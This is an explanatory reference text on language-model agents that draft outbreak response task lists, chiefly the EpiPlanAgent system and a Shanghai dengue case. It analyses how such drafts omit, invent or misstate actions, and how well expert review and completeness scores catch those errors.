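# Language-model agents that draft outbreak response task lists: errors in the drafts and the human review meant to catch them

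## What an outbreak task list contains and how a draft can go wrong

An outbreak task list sets out the actions a health agency must take after a clinic or laboratory reports a case of an infectious disease. Each entry names a task, the body responsible and the time allowed. Public health staff usually compile the list by hand from official guidelines and their own experience. Since 2025, researchers have also built software that drafts the list in minutes using a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An expert then corrects and approves the draft. *EpiPlanAgent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, developed in Shanghai for eight diseases.

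The expert's review matters because a draft can look finished and still be wrong. To judge the review, readers need to know what a correct list contains, who decides that, and how a draft can differ from it. Dengue, a viral fever that *Aedes* mosquitoes carry between people, is a good example because hospitals, laboratories and mosquito-control crews all have to respond at the same time.

### The first days after a reported case

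Most of the early work is local. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the 7-1-7 Alliance, a partnership that helps countries respond faster to outbreaks, usually a municipality or district leads the first investigation and higher levels of government supply money and technical help.

For example, China's national dengue protocol, China CDC's *登革热防控方案（2025年版）* (2025), requires hospitals to enter suspected cases in the national reporting system within 24 hours. Staff of the county's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then work with the hospital to reconstruct where the patient went. They draw a core zone with a radius of at least 100 metres around the patient's home, workplace and any other place where the patient spent long periods while infectious, and an alert zone extending 200 metres beyond it. Crews kill adult mosquitoes and clear the standing water where larvae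 grow. If the patient caught the virus locally, staff also go door to door in the core zone looking for other patients. Meanwhile, the hospital keeps the known patient behind nets and screens so that mosquitoes can't pick up the virus and pass it on.

This routine is not enough for a larger outbreak. Jay Varma, a physician who has directed emergency responses, explains in Healthbeat's *How AI can help strengthen emergency response to public health threats* that an agency then moves staff from their normal jobs into an incident management system, a temporary organisation with its own leadership, planning, logistics, operations and communications roles. It may hold meetings as often as every eight hours, seven days a week. Staff going off duty have to hand over a clear written account of who is doing what, and that account often becomes the official record used to establish legal accountability.

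### What each entry contains

Mao and colleagues store every official action as a record with seven fields: the action, its trigger condition, the work requirement, the responsible party for high-risk events, the responsible party for low-risk events, the time limit and the termination condition. In their record for a dengue epidemiological investigation, the trigger is a confirmed, suspected or clinically diagnosed case. The work requirement covers the onset of illness, medical visits, laboratory results and the patient's movements from 14 days before the illness until isolation from mosquitoes. The district CDC investigates low-risk events alone and high-risk events jointly with the city CDC. The time limit is 24 hours, and the task ends when the investigators submit their report.

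Each field prevents a particular kind of confusion. The trigger condition, the fact about the outbreak that makes the action necessary, keeps an agency from doing everything in the manual for every case. The work requirement turns a heading such as "mosquito control" into specific work that a crew can do and a supervisor can inspect. Naming a responsible party keeps two offices from each assuming that the other has responded.

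Termination conditions get less attention than deadlines, but they matter because someone has to decide when to stop spraying. Under the Chinese protocol, emergency mosquito work in the core and alert zones can end after 24 days without a new case, provided that the core zone also has a Breteau index (the number of water containers with larvae per 100 houses) below 5 and a catch of no more than 0.9 adult mosquitoes per net per hour.

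Mao and colleagues' software drafts lists with only four kinds of field: action, work requirement, responsible party and time limit. A field team may find the shorter format easier to use, but a reviewer who has only the draft cannot see which fact about the case is the reason for a step, or when the step should end.

### Where the rules and time limits come from

Most of a task list's content comes from national technical guidelines, but local rules can change it substantially. The Shanghai record allows 24 hours for the investigation and its report, whereas the national protocol gives county staff 72 hours after confirmation to file the investigation form for an imported case or the first case in a cluster. A reviewer who knew only the national protocol might approve a 72-hour deadline in a Shanghai draft.

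Differences between countries are even wider. The California Department of Public Health's *Guidance for Surveillance of and Response to Invasive Aedes Mosquitoes* (2025) assigns dengue patient follow-up to the local health department and mosquito control to a separate vector control agency. It also suggests waiting about 45 days without new cases, three times the period the virus needs to develop inside a mosquito, before concluding that transmission has stopped. China's waiting period is 24 days. Using either place's period in the other's task list would be an error, even though both are official.

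The International Health Regulations sit above the national rules. They are a legally binding agreement under the World Health Organization (WHO) on diseases that could cross borders. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the provisions that WHO's member states amended in 2024, which took effect on 19 September 2025 according to Burci (2026), *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*. Two time limits matter most for a task list. National authorities must be able to assess every report of an urgent event within 48 hours. If they find that the event may constitute a public health emergency of international concern, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A single case of smallpox or of a new influenza subtype always requires notification. The Regulations list dengue as an example of a disease of special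 national or regional concern, for which officials first follow a set decision procedure.

Such a rule becomes a task only when a country assigns it to specific people or organisations. Under the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the UK's designated contact point for WHO prepares the notification with disease experts from the UK Health Security Agency, and the health department signs it off before it goes out. A UK task list that assigned the sign-off to the experts would be wrong even if it stated the 24-hour limit correctly.

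The 7-1-7 target has a different purpose. It is a yardstick for performance, and WHO has adopted it as an indicator in its work programme for 2025 to 2028. An outbreak should come to light within seven days of emerging, a public health authority should hear of it within one day of detection, and the first response should be complete within seven days after that. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, list the seven actions that make up this first response:

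- start an investigation or send a team;
- analyse the outbreak's burden, severity and risk factors, and make an initial risk assessment;
- obtain laboratory confirmation of the cause;
- begin case management and infection control in health facilities;
- begin countermeasures in the affected communities;
- begin risk communication and community engagement;
- set up a coordination mechanism.

The two documents use the word "notification" differently, which can easily mislead anyone who drafts from both. In 7-1-7, it means that news of the outbreak reaches the first authority responsible for acting, often a district office. In the Regulations, it means a formal message from a government to WHO. Both have a one-day limit, but the limits start at different moments and apply to different people.

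Agencies often miss these targets. Bochner and colleagues found that 11 of 41 events in five countries (27%) met all three. More recent figures are higher. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* reports 43% of 134 events in Liberia, and *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) reports half of 1,435 events in Thailand. Governments chose the events in the first study, so the three figures do not show a trend. Officials in that study named 56 bottlenecks to response, including nine related to funds and other resources, seven to laboratory confirmation, seven to shortages of countermeasures or protective equipment, and one to inadequate risk assessments or plans. If that pattern is typical, spending a few more minutes checking a draft will rarely make a response late.

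### Language models, agents, retrieval and hallucination

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to prompts. It builds each reply piece by piece, repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. This basic process does not include checking the output against a guideline.

An agent is a system that runs a language model through several steps to finish a task, with access to tools or stored documents. In *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, Yang, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent in epidemiology might, for example, break a problem into parts, query a database of clinical guidelines, run a transmission model and draft an alert to the health authorities. To draft a task list, an agent could identify the disease, work out which trigger conditions the case meets, and write the entries.

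Retrieval means fetching documents from a stored collection, called the knowledge base, and placing them in the model's prompt so that it depends less on what it learned in training. If the knowledge base contains the right dengue rules, retrieval can give them to the model, but the model can still make mistakes when it selects from them and writes the task list.

A hallucination is content that a model makes up. In a task list, it is an action or detail that neither the guidelines nor the case report supports. It tends to be plausible because the model produces plausible text. Varma favours using these tools in emergencies but warns that they are sometimes "horribly wrong" in this way, and wants a skilled person to review every text before it goes out.

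### Five kinds of error

A draft can leave something out, invent something, conflict with the standard in force, set a wrong deadline or name the wrong responsible party. The last two errors also conflict with the standard, but it makes sense to count them separately because each appears in its own field, where a reviewer can check it directly. The examples below compare hypothetical drafts for a locally acquired dengue case in a Chinese province that has *Aedes* mosquitoes with the 2025 protocol.

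| Error | What the draft contains | China CDC's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted step | No search for other patients in nearby homes | Staff search homes in the core zone |
| Invented step | Fourteen days' quarantine for the patient's classmates | Health monitoring for people who shared the patient's exposure; dengue does not pass directly between people |
| Conflict with a standard | Emergency mosquito control only once the Breteau index reaches 5 | Emergency control after any confirmed case in the mosquito season |
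| Wrong deadline | Seven days to bring adult mosquitoes in the core zone down to a safe level | Three days |
| Wrong responsible party | The hospital files the report of a cluster | The county CDC files it, within two hours |

Omitting the search for patients could do the most damage. A patient nobody finds sleeps without a net and keeps infecting mosquitoes, and the first sign of the mistake may be a second group of cases some weeks later.

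An invented step does immediate harm to people who pose no danger. The classmates lose two weeks, and someone who could have been emptying water containers has to supervise them. Under the International Health Regulations, public health responses are to be "commensurate with and restricted to public health risks", with full respect for people's dignity and human rights. Less drastic invented steps, such as unnecessary laboratory tests or an extra daily report, still take staff hours in a week when there are none to spare. Yang and colleagues warn that resources can go to the wrong place when officials accept a confidently worded but mistaken output without scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias.

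The conflict over the Breteau index could occur in practice. China CDC's *登革热媒介伊蚊控制指南*, an undated mosquito-control guide that appears to predate the 2025 protocol, made emergency control depend on that same threshold in the core zone and on a higher one in the alert zone. Software with the old guide in its knowledge base could reproduce it accurately and still send a crew to count larvae when the crew should be spraying. Retrieval doesn't prevent this error, because it comes from the guide rather than from something the model invented.

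An agent could also plausibly write seven days as the deadline for controlling adult mosquitoes in the core zone. The protocol's limit for that task is three days, but right beside it is the seven-day limit for bringing larvae under control in the alert zone. The mistake leaves infected mosquitoes biting for up to four days longer. A deadline that is too short also does harm, because it pulls crews away from more urgent work.

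If a draft assigns a task to the wrong party, probably nobody will do it. Hospitals report individual dengue cases within 24 hours, so a hospital assigned the cluster report may believe it has already complied. The county CDC, which has two hours to file that report, sees the task assigned to the hospital and has no reason to start. In other cases, the named party may lack the legal authority or equipment to do the task, but it will discover this when it tries.

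### Why an omission is hard to see

A reviewer can find invented steps, which are actions in the draft that the guidelines don't require for the case, by checking each entry against the guidelines. The same check will find wrong deadlines and wrong responsible bodies, because the draft gives a number or a name to compare with the standard. To find omissions, the reviewer needs a full list of the required actions, which the draft doesn't provide. The reviewer has to assemble that list from memory or from the documents, deciding for each possible action whether the case meets its trigger condition.

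Suppose the guidelines require 16 actions and a draft contains 13 of them, all correct. Someone who checks the draft line by line will make 13 comparisons and find no fault, although nearly a fifth of the response is missing. This is why Mao and colleagues had experts grade lists against a checklist derived from national guidelines. Their completeness score is the share of required actions that a list contains:

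completeness = 100 × (number of actions in both D and G) ÷ (number of actions in G)

The imaginary draft scores 81%. It would still score 81% if it also included an order to quarantine the classmates, because the formula does not penalize entries that should not be there.

A reviewer also cannot tell from the draft alone whether a step is missing because the case did not call for it or because the model dropped it. In the 7-1-7 Alliance's records of response times, a blank could likewise mean that an action was not needed or that nobody collected the date, so the Alliance instructs officials to write "not applicable" for actions that an event did not need. A draft could similarly list each action the model ruled out, with the trigger condition that the case did not meet, so that the reviewer could challenge the exclusion.

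The hardest error to notice is a gap in an entry that is otherwise right. Mao and colleagues describe a student who fell ill with dengue in July 2025 while living in a university dormitory and interning at a company. Investigators drew a risk area around each site. At the company they caught 8.67 adult mosquitoes per net per hour, more than nine times the safe level. An entry for mosquito control around the dormitory alone would have named the right action, crew and deadline but left out the company.

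## How one agent turns a case report into a task list

EpiPlanAgent drafted the list for the student with dengue. Mao and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai CDC described the system in December 2025. They published its prompts, a sample record from its knowledge base and parts of the lists it drafted for her case. Readers can use these to follow the case from the first report to the finished entries and see where mistakes can enter.

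Staff give the system the text of the case report, the patient's basic details and a short structured record containing the disease, the risk level and the teams that must respond. Risk levels run from A to D, and A and B count as high. A program called SigmaFlow then runs the steps in order, passing each result to the next step. One step is an ordinary file lookup. In the others, SigmaFlow inserts the case details into a fixed prompt and a language model writes the reply.

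### What the knowledge base holds

Mao and colleagues built the knowledge base from more than 40 official sources. It has one file for each of eight diseases: influenza, COVID-19, whooping cough, dengue, chikungunya, cholera, mpox, and hand, foot and mouth disease. Each file lists the actions a case of that disease might require, in the seven-field format described earlier.

Whoever compiles such a file has to choose between official documents that disagree. China CDC helped write a national standard on emergency mosquito control that took effect in January 2022. That standard gives crews one week to bring adult mosquitoes in the core zone below the limit, while China CDC's 2025 protocol gives them three days. The standard also requires 25 days without a new case before emergency work can end, one more than the protocol. An undated monitoring guide from China CDC, apparently older than both,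 sets the core zone's radius at up to 200 metres and lets the work end with as many as 2 adult mosquitoes per person per hour, and both figures differ from the protocol's.

None of the seven fields holds the source document or its date, so a reviewer could not tell from the record whether a number was outdated. A reviewer who doubted a deadline would have to search the original guidelines to find where it came from. In the sample record, the time limit field contains only "24 hours" and does not say when that period begins, so the reviewer has to know whether to count from the hospital's report or from laboratory confirmation.

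The files also go out of date because the knowledge base is static, a limitation Mao and colleagues acknowledge. Since they published, Shanghai has issued a 2026 guide to controlling *Aedes albopictus*, the city's main dengue mosquito. WHO's *Operational manual on larval source management* (2026) has extended guidance that previously dealt with malaria to cover *Aedes* mosquitoes. Someone would have to read both documents, decide whether they change any of the stored actions and edit the records by hand.

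### Identifying the disease

The first prompt contains the case report and a list of candidate diseases, with an instruction to pick one. This was easy in the student's case because staff had already entered the disease as dengue in the structured record.

The list of eight diseases has no entry for "other" or "not sure". If a hospital reported Zika, which the same mosquitoes carry, the model would probably pick dengue as the closest match. Much of the mosquito work would still be right, and the national standard that China CDC helped to write can serve as a reference for Zika outbreaks. But Zika also spreads through sex, which a dengue file would not need to cover. A new respiratory virus could lead to a worse result, because the model might choose influenza or COVID-19 and the later steps would then produce an orderly list for a disease the patient does not have. Mao and colleagues acknowledge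 that the system has limited ability to adapt to new pathogens that lack structured guidelines. Their prompt gives the model no way to stop and pass the case to a person.

A mix-up between two diseases that are both on the list could be harder to notice. Dengue and chikungunya both cause fever and are spread by the same mosquitoes, so tasks such as spraying or clearing water would look much the same for either disease, and the finished task list has no field for the disease. A simple safeguard would be to compare the model's answer with the disease in the structured record and stop if they differ. The published workflow doesn't include that comparison.

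### Fetching the stored actions

EpiPlanAgent looks up files by exact disease name. Given "Dengue Fever", it retrieves the dengue file and passes everything in it to the next step. Many retrieval systems instead search by similarity. They convert each passage and the query into lists of numbers, then fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. This kind of search can miss a relevant rule if its wording is unusual.

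Retrieving a whole file by disease name is a sensible choice for eight well-organised files. The search cannot overlook a stored action, but it will miss any that the compilers left out. The first step is decisive, because a wrong disease name retrieves the wrong file. The model receives every action that any dengue case might need, so it still has to work out which ones this case needs.

### Turning trigger conditions into yes-or-no points

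To narrow the list, the model first reads all the trigger conditions in the file and splits them into separate points. For example, "Confirmed, suspected, or clinically diagnosed case" becomes three points. In the next prompt, the model receives these points and the case report, and fills in an answer for each point, such as "Confirmed cases: Yes" or "Suspected cases: No".

Splitting a condition into separate points removes the words that joined them, so the points no longer show whether an action needs all of them or any one of them. Under China CDC's protocol, for example, emergency mosquito control applies only when there is a confirmed case, the mosquitoes are in their active season and the province has *Aedes* mosquitoes. The model receives the original records again when it drafts the list, so it can still recover the rule, but there is no published check on whether it does so correctly.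 If it omitted a point, such as the season, it might list mosquito control in January or leave it out in August.

Mao and colleagues have the model split the trigger conditions during the run, although these depend only on the disease, not on the case. An agency could instead split them once, have an epidemiologist check the result, and save it with each "and" and "or" intact. Ordinary code could then work out exactly which actions follow from a given set of answers.

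The answers are a harder problem, because much about an outbreak is unknown on the first day. The example in the prompt contains only "yes" and "no". The model is allowed to write "unknown", but models tend to follow the examples they receive. The prompts also contain no rule for how to handle an action whose trigger is uncertain.

If the knowledge base followed the national standard, emergency mosquito control after a case would depend on a Breteau index of at least 5 or a similar result from mosquito traps. Probably nobody will have counted larvae when the hospital's report arrives, since the standard allows two days for the first survey. An answer of "no" would then remove mosquito control from the list when an early start matters most, and a reviewer would see only a shorter list. If "unknown" were a permitted answer, the agent could add the survey as a task and mark mosquito control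 as waiting for its result.

The wording of the condition avoided this problem in the student's case. Nobody yet knew where she had caught dengue, but the point to fill in was "local infection possibility", so the model could correctly answer "yes". Other conditions in the file could use similar wording, but the compilers would have to decide for each action whether a possibility is enough to send out a crew.

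### Writing the entries

The drafting prompt combines the risk level, the patient's details, the yes-or-no answers and all the stored actions. Mao and colleagues instruct the model to "select the next task list from the candidate plans" and to write each task in the four-field format.

This one instruction gives the model three jobs. It has to decide which trigger conditions the case meets, and a mistake here leaves out a required action or adds an unnecessary one. It has to take the responsible party from the field for the right risk level. If it makes a mistake here, or if staff entered the wrong risk level at the start, the work goes to the wrong office. It also has to write the text of every entry, because its output is a new document and not a set of pointers to the records. In doing so, it can change a number, drop a condition or add a detail that appears nowhere in the file.

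None of the five published prompts includes an instruction to compare the finished list with the records. The paper's abstract describes a system that generates and validates plans and has simulation modules, but Mao and colleagues propose a "verification agent" to test plans before anyone adopts them only as future work, along with an interface in which experts could review and change a draft. In the published system, whoever reads the draft has to check it. Later sections of this reference describe software that checks a finished list.

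### Whether exact-match retrieval rules out hallucination

Mao and colleagues claim that the retrieved data are free of hallucination because they come from verified guidelines. This is true of the records when the system fetches them, provided that the compilers made no mistakes. But they extend the claim to the final list, writing that the model filters and synthesises the records into it, "ensuring the plan is both comprehensive and compliant with public health standards". Retrieval can't ensure that, because the model selects from the records and writes the list afterwards.

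One action, the epidemiological investigation, appears in the paper both as a stored record and as a task in the student's list, so readers can compare the two.

| Field | Stored record | Drafted task |
|---|---|---|
| Work requirement | Basic information, onset of illness, medical visits, laboratory results; movements from 14 days before onset until isolation from mosquitoes | Preliminary investigation, including movements in the 14 days before isolation |
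| Responsible party, high risk | The city CDC's infectious disease institute and the district CDC | The city CDC and the district CDC |
| Time limit | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The draft kept the deadline but changed the period to investigate. The student fell ill on 26 July, so under the stored record investigators should trace her movements from 12 July. If a hospital had isolated her a week after she fell ill, the drafted wording would start the period on 19 July, leaving out the days from 8 to 14 days before the illness. According to China CDC, dengue usually appears 5 to 9 days after a bite but can take up to 14, so the missing week could easily include the bite that infected her.

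The drafted task also names the city CDC as a whole, where the record names a particular institute within it. Staff in a large agency would probably resolve this with a phone call, but the draft still loses information in the field meant to prevent confusion about who acts.

The model may not have caused these differences. Mao and colleagues translated the lists from Chinese and printed an excerpt, and they could have shortened the wording themselves. The investigators reported on the student's travel in the 14 days before *onset*, which is the correct period. The comparison shows that a small change of wording between a correct record and a draft can alter the work and still look natural, but it does not prove that the model made an error.

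The controlled test in the next section gives another reason to doubt the broad claim. Even after a second round, the dengue lists contained on average only 81.5% of the required actions. If retrieval fetches the whole file every time, the missing actions were either never in the file or were lost after retrieval. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on the model's reasoning and ability to follow instructions, especially when it identifies the disease and writes the list.

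An agency could reduce the risk by having the model return only the identification numbers of the actions it selects, then using ordinary code to copy the wording, deadline and responsible party from the records. This would prevent the model from altering those details, though it could still choose the wrong actions. The text would also be less specific, because the stored records don't include case details such as the company where a particular patient worked. The agency could put those details in a separate notes field, so that a reviewer would know which words were official and which came from the model.

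### The first list for the dengue case

The 24-year-old student lived in a city that the paper calls City S. She was diagnosed while visiting another province, and the local CDC there alerted City S. Because she might have caught the virus in City S, the city's CDC had to investigate at once. In the structured record, the event had a risk level of B and required both a city team and a district team.

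EpiPlanAgent drafted 13 tasks, and Mao and colleagues printed five of them. The district CDC was to send a team within two hours and collect mosquito samples within 48 hours. The city and district CDCs were to investigate the case and draw the risk areas within 24 hours, and to carry out emergency mosquito control with "3 days to show effect".

The mosquito-related details can be set beside the two national documents that were in force at the time.

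| Detail | Drafted list | Protocol, China CDC, 2025 | National standard, co-written by China CDC, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core zone | At least 100 m around home and workplace | At least 100 m around home, workplace and other places of long stay while infectious | At least 100 m around home, workplace or similar site |
| Alert zone | 200 m beyond the core zone | 200 m beyond the core zone | Out to 400 m from the site |
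| Outer monitoring zone | Not in the printed tasks | Required | Required |
| Adult mosquitoes, core zone | "3 days to show effect" | Safe level within 3 days | Below the limit within 1 week |
| Larvae, core zone | No separate deadline | Breteau index below 5 within 5 days | Breteau index below 5 within 1 week |
| Larvae, alert zone | No separate deadline | Breteau index below 5 within 7 days | Breteau index below 5 within 2 weeks |

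The draft correctly follows the newer document where the two differ, which suggests that the dengue file was up to date when the system drafted the list. The draft's 24-hour limit for drawing the risk areas also matches the one day the protocol allows for a cluster of cases.

Sources outside China also support these distances. *Dengue Vector Management in Dengue Outbreaks* (Barrera, 2025) recommends concentrated mosquito control within 100 metres of imported cases where dengue is not endemic. American guidance, which China CDC has published in a partial translation, advises clearing breeding sites within 100 to 200 metres of a patient's home. According to Shanghai's 2026 guide, most *Aedes albopictus* range no more than 200 metres from where they breed and rest.

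WHO's guidance is less useful for checking an individual entry. Runge-Ranzinger's *Technical handbook for dengue surveillance, dengue outbreak prediction/detection and outbreak response* gives national officials a framework for writing their own contingency plan and states that it is not an implementation guideline. To check the deadline or the responsible office in a particular city, a reviewer has to use national and local rules.

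The draft conflicts with the protocol mainly in its mosquito-control deadline. "Show effect" is a much easier target than the protocol's safe level. A crew that cut the count from 8.67 to 5 would have shown an effect but left more than five times the permitted number. The draft also applies one deadline to both zones and every method, although the protocol has separate limits for larvae. A supervisor with only this entry could not tell whether the crew had finished.

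Two other entries are worth checking. The printed deployment task sends only a district team, although the structured record called for a city team too. Sending the city team may be one of the eight tasks that Mao and colleagues did not print. The two-hour limit for sending the team is not in the national protocol, whose two-hour limit is for reporting an outbreak event. The deployment limit may well come from a local rule, as the 24-hour investigation deadline does, but the draft doesn't give its source.

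### How feedback produces the second list

After the teams start work, staff enter the findings, and the system drafts a new task list. The prompt is almost the same as before, but it adds the previous task list and the feedback, and asks for "the next round" of tasks from the same stored actions.

For the student, the feedback included the two risk areas and the high mosquito count at the company. It also included the news that she had not left the city in the 14 days before she fell ill, which made local infection more likely, and that the province where she was diagnosed had sent genetic sequencing results for the virus.

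The model replied with five tasks:

- compare the patient's virus with local and imported strains, within 7 days;
- return to the field to ask about mosquito bites and examine places with many mosquitoes, within 24 hours;
- test the captured mosquitoes for the virus and identify its type, within 24 hours;
- carry out a new risk assessment, within 24 hours;
- organise 14 days of medical observation for people who shared the patient's exposure.

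Mao and colleagues present this as evidence that the system adapts to new facts, and to a degree it is. The comparison of strains uses the sequencing results, and the return visit follows from the mosquito counts. Both fit China CDC's protocol, under which staff analyse the virus's genes in important cases to look for the source of infection.

The 14-day observation is harder to judge. For a locally acquired case, the protocol requires health monitoring of people who shared the exposure but does not say for how long. It mentions 14 days only for the travelling companions of an imported case, who monitor their own health. Fourteen days is reasonable because dengue normally takes no longer than that to appear, and a local rule may require it. Still, a reviewer with only the national protocol could confirm that monitoring is required, but not that it should last 14 days or that the community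 should organise it as medical observation.

The prompt that fills in the yes-or-no points uses only the original case report. In the published description of the second round, new facts from feedback go directly into the drafting prompt as text, and the description doesn't mention filling in the points again. If the first day's answers are kept, the model could receive an old "no" together with feedback that contradicts it, without any instruction about which to use.

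The feedback also consists of results from the field rather than an expert's corrections to the draft, although a reviewer could presumably type a correction into the same space. Mao and colleagues propose using expert feedback to improve the prompts and stored records as future work. Until then, correcting a deadline in one patient's list would leave the stored record unchanged, and the same mistake could return with the next patient.

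### The missing mosquito-control task

None of the five tasks in the second list is to kill mosquitoes or clear standing water, even though the count of adult mosquitoes at the company would have to fall by about 90% to reach the safe level.

The omission may be harmless. The first list already contained emergency mosquito control in the core and alert zones, and its core zone included the patient's workplace. A crew may have been spraying at the company when the system drafted the second list. A count taken before the spraying would be the starting point, while one taken afterwards would mean that the treatment had failed and the crew needed a new plan. China CDC's protocol requires measurements before and after each treatment for this reason, but the published feedback does not include the time of the count.

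In either case, the work had to continue, because the company was far from meeting the conditions for ending it. A district official could not learn this from the second list, because the four fields do not include a task's status and "next round" could mean that the five new tasks add to the earlier 13 or replace them. An official who read the second list as the complete current plan might send the spraying crew home.

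Other tasks also became more urgent once local infection looked likely, such as searching nearby homes for other patients. Under the protocol, hospitals must also begin testing people with a fever above 38°C but no signs of an acute respiratory infection. If this was the district's first local case in five years, the district CDC had two hours to report it as a public health event. None of these tasks appears in the second list or among the five printed tasks from the first. They could all be among the eight unprinted tasks, but the two-hour report would have depended on a finding that arrived only with the feedback.

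A small format change would fix most of this. Each new list could carry forward every unfinished task, with its status and the termination condition already stored in the knowledge base. The company's entry would then show that mosquito control was still in progress, that the latest count was 8.67, and that work could not stop until the count fell to 0.9 and the other conditions were met.

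## The controlled test of assisted planning

The student's case is one example, and the developers chose it. To compare the agent with people doing the same job by hand, Mao and colleagues ran a test with 25 public health professionals (eight senior, nine intermediate and eight junior) and 16 outbreak scenarios covering all eight diseases. Three experts graded the plans against a checklist of required actions drawn from national guidelines.

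Mao and colleagues reported the main measure, a completeness score, for manual plans, the agent's first draft and a second draft after feedback. The third column below converts each score into the number of actions a plan would miss from a hypothetical checklist of 20. For the manual plans, that is 20 × (1 − 0.687), or about 6.3.

| Plan | Completeness | Missing out of 20 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
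| Written by hand | 68.7% | 6.3 | 24.5 minutes |
| Agent, first draft | 78.0% | 4.4 | 1.8 minutes |
| Agent, after feedback | 82.4% | 3.5 | 1.5 minutes |

If the results are taken at face value, the assisted lists left out 44% fewer required actions than the manual ones and took much less time to produce. The reduction in omissions is a substantial benefit because reviewers find omissions hard to spot. Professionals working by hand missed nearly a third of the required actions, so an agency that rejected the agent and kept its old method would still have a serious problem with omissions. But the assisted lists also need human review, since they left out three or four of every 20 required actions.

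The agent's first draft is the fairer match for the manual plans, since Mao and colleagues report no second round for them. The agent's advantage is then 9.3 percentage points, or about two actions in 20.

Some of this advantage may not require a language model, because the agent starts from a stored list of actions and a written list can help people on its own. AHRQ PSNet's *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, a summary on a US patient-safety site, describes an experiment in which surgical teams handled simulated emergencies with or without written checklists. Every team performed better with them. Teams with checklists were three-quarters less likely to miss key life-saving steps, according to Harvard Gazette's *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises*. A district office could print the stored dengue actions for its planners, but nobody knows how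 much of the 9.3 points that would deliver.

### Results by disease and seniority

After feedback, the agent's scores were similar for all eight diseases.

| Disease | Completeness | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 85.1% | 1.2 |
| Cholera | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Influenza | 83.5% | 1.4 |
| Mpox | 82.9% | 1.5 |
| Dengue | 81.5% | 1.6 |
| Chikungunya | 80.8% | 1.7 |
| Whooping cough | 80.2% | 1.7 |
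| Hand, foot and mouth disease | 79.8% | 1.8 |

Mao and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 ranked first because the pandemic produced extensive, highly structured guidelines, while protocols for hand, foot and mouth disease may be less standardised or change more often. This is plausible, but the gap between the two diseases is only about one action in 20, and the sixteen scenarios average just two per disease. If each scenario had 20 required actions, missing two more of a disease's 40 actions would produce nearly the whole gap, and one awkward scenario could cause that.

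The more useful finding is that the agent did not fail badly on any of the eight diseases. But each disease had a file in the knowledge base, so an agency can't use the scores to predict how the agent would do on a disease without one.

Seniority made even less difference. Plans by senior staff using the agent scored 83.5%, those by intermediate staff 82.0% and those by juniors 81.7%. Seniors took 1.3 minutes and juniors 1.7. Mao and colleagues conclude that the system standardises quality, so that a junior can produce a plan about as complete as a senior's.

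That may be right, but the breakdown covers only assisted plans. Without the manual scores for each group, it is impossible to tell whether juniors started further behind. The software also drafts from the same case text whoever uses it, so scores would be similar if people passed its drafts on largely unchanged. If senior staff had been spotting and adding missing actions, their lead should have been larger than 1.8 points, which is about a third of an action in 20. The small gap is therefore mildly discouraging for anyone who relies on expert review to fill in omissions.

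### What the completeness score misses

A dengue list could include all 20 required actions and still contain three errors: a quarantine order for the patient's classmates, a seven-day deadline for a three-day mosquito-control task, and a report assigned to the hospital instead of the county CDC. This list would score 100% if graders gave credit whenever a required action appeared. Stricter graders could refuse credit for an entry with the wrong deadline or office, but the definition of the score doesn't require them to. Even they couldn't deduct anything for the quarantine order, because the score ignores additions.

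The score also favours long lists. An agent that printed every action in the dengue file, whether or not the case called for it, could score close to 100% while leaving the district to work out which tasks to do. A second measure would expose this:

supported share = 100 × (number of actions in both D and G) ÷ (number of actions in D)

D is the draft and G is the set of actions that the guidelines require for the case. If two drafts each contain 16 of 20 required actions, and one also contains eight that aren't required, both are 80% complete, but the supported share is 67% for the draft with the extra actions and 100% for the other.

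Research on related tasks shows that models can include the key points much more often than they keep to the source. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave language models passages from UK public health guidance, asked them 760 questions about it, and used another model to grade the answers. For medium and large models, typically 88% to 97% of answers included all the key points. But even the best model kept to the relevant passage in only 64% of its answers. The other 36% added advice or claims that were not in the passage. Some of these additions may have been correct, because the grader saw only one passage and could not check them against the rest of the guidance. In a task list, though, a rule from the guidance is still an error if it applies to a different situation.

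Documents written for patients show a similar pattern. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent content* compared 70 pairs of texts. Reviewers found omissions in 8.6% of the model's texts and 20.0% of the physicians', so counting only omissions would have made the model's texts look safer, although the difference could be due to chance. They found invented content in 27.1% of the model's texts and none of the physicians', a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

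Another weakness is that every action counts equally. A list that lacks the door-to-door search for other dengue patients loses the same five points as one that lacks a routine report. Averages can therefore hide the loss of a vital task, since an agent could lose one, gain two minor tasks and score higher.

The checklist came from national guidelines, so it may not include duties that a city adds. If it contained an outdated national rule, a plan could follow that rule without losing marks. Even a perfect score would cover only what the guidelines require, and Li, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *A task-oriented framework for dynamic generation of public health emergency plans* that the wording of Chinese emergency plans differs considerably from that of records of actual responses.

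### Why a correlation of 0.92 is not agreement

Mao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 0.96) between EpiPlanAgent's scores and the experts' judgment scores. They take this as evidence that the agent's plans align closely with the judgment and priorities of experienced professionals.

A correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can be close to 1 even when raters agree poorly. If one grader always gives 20 points less than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using correlation in place of a measure of agreement.

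*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as graders of written answers. The scores of 36 models correlated with human scores at 0.80 or higher, but nine of those 36 failed a stricter test of whether they agreed with people as much as people agree with each other.

The stricter test uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

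κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

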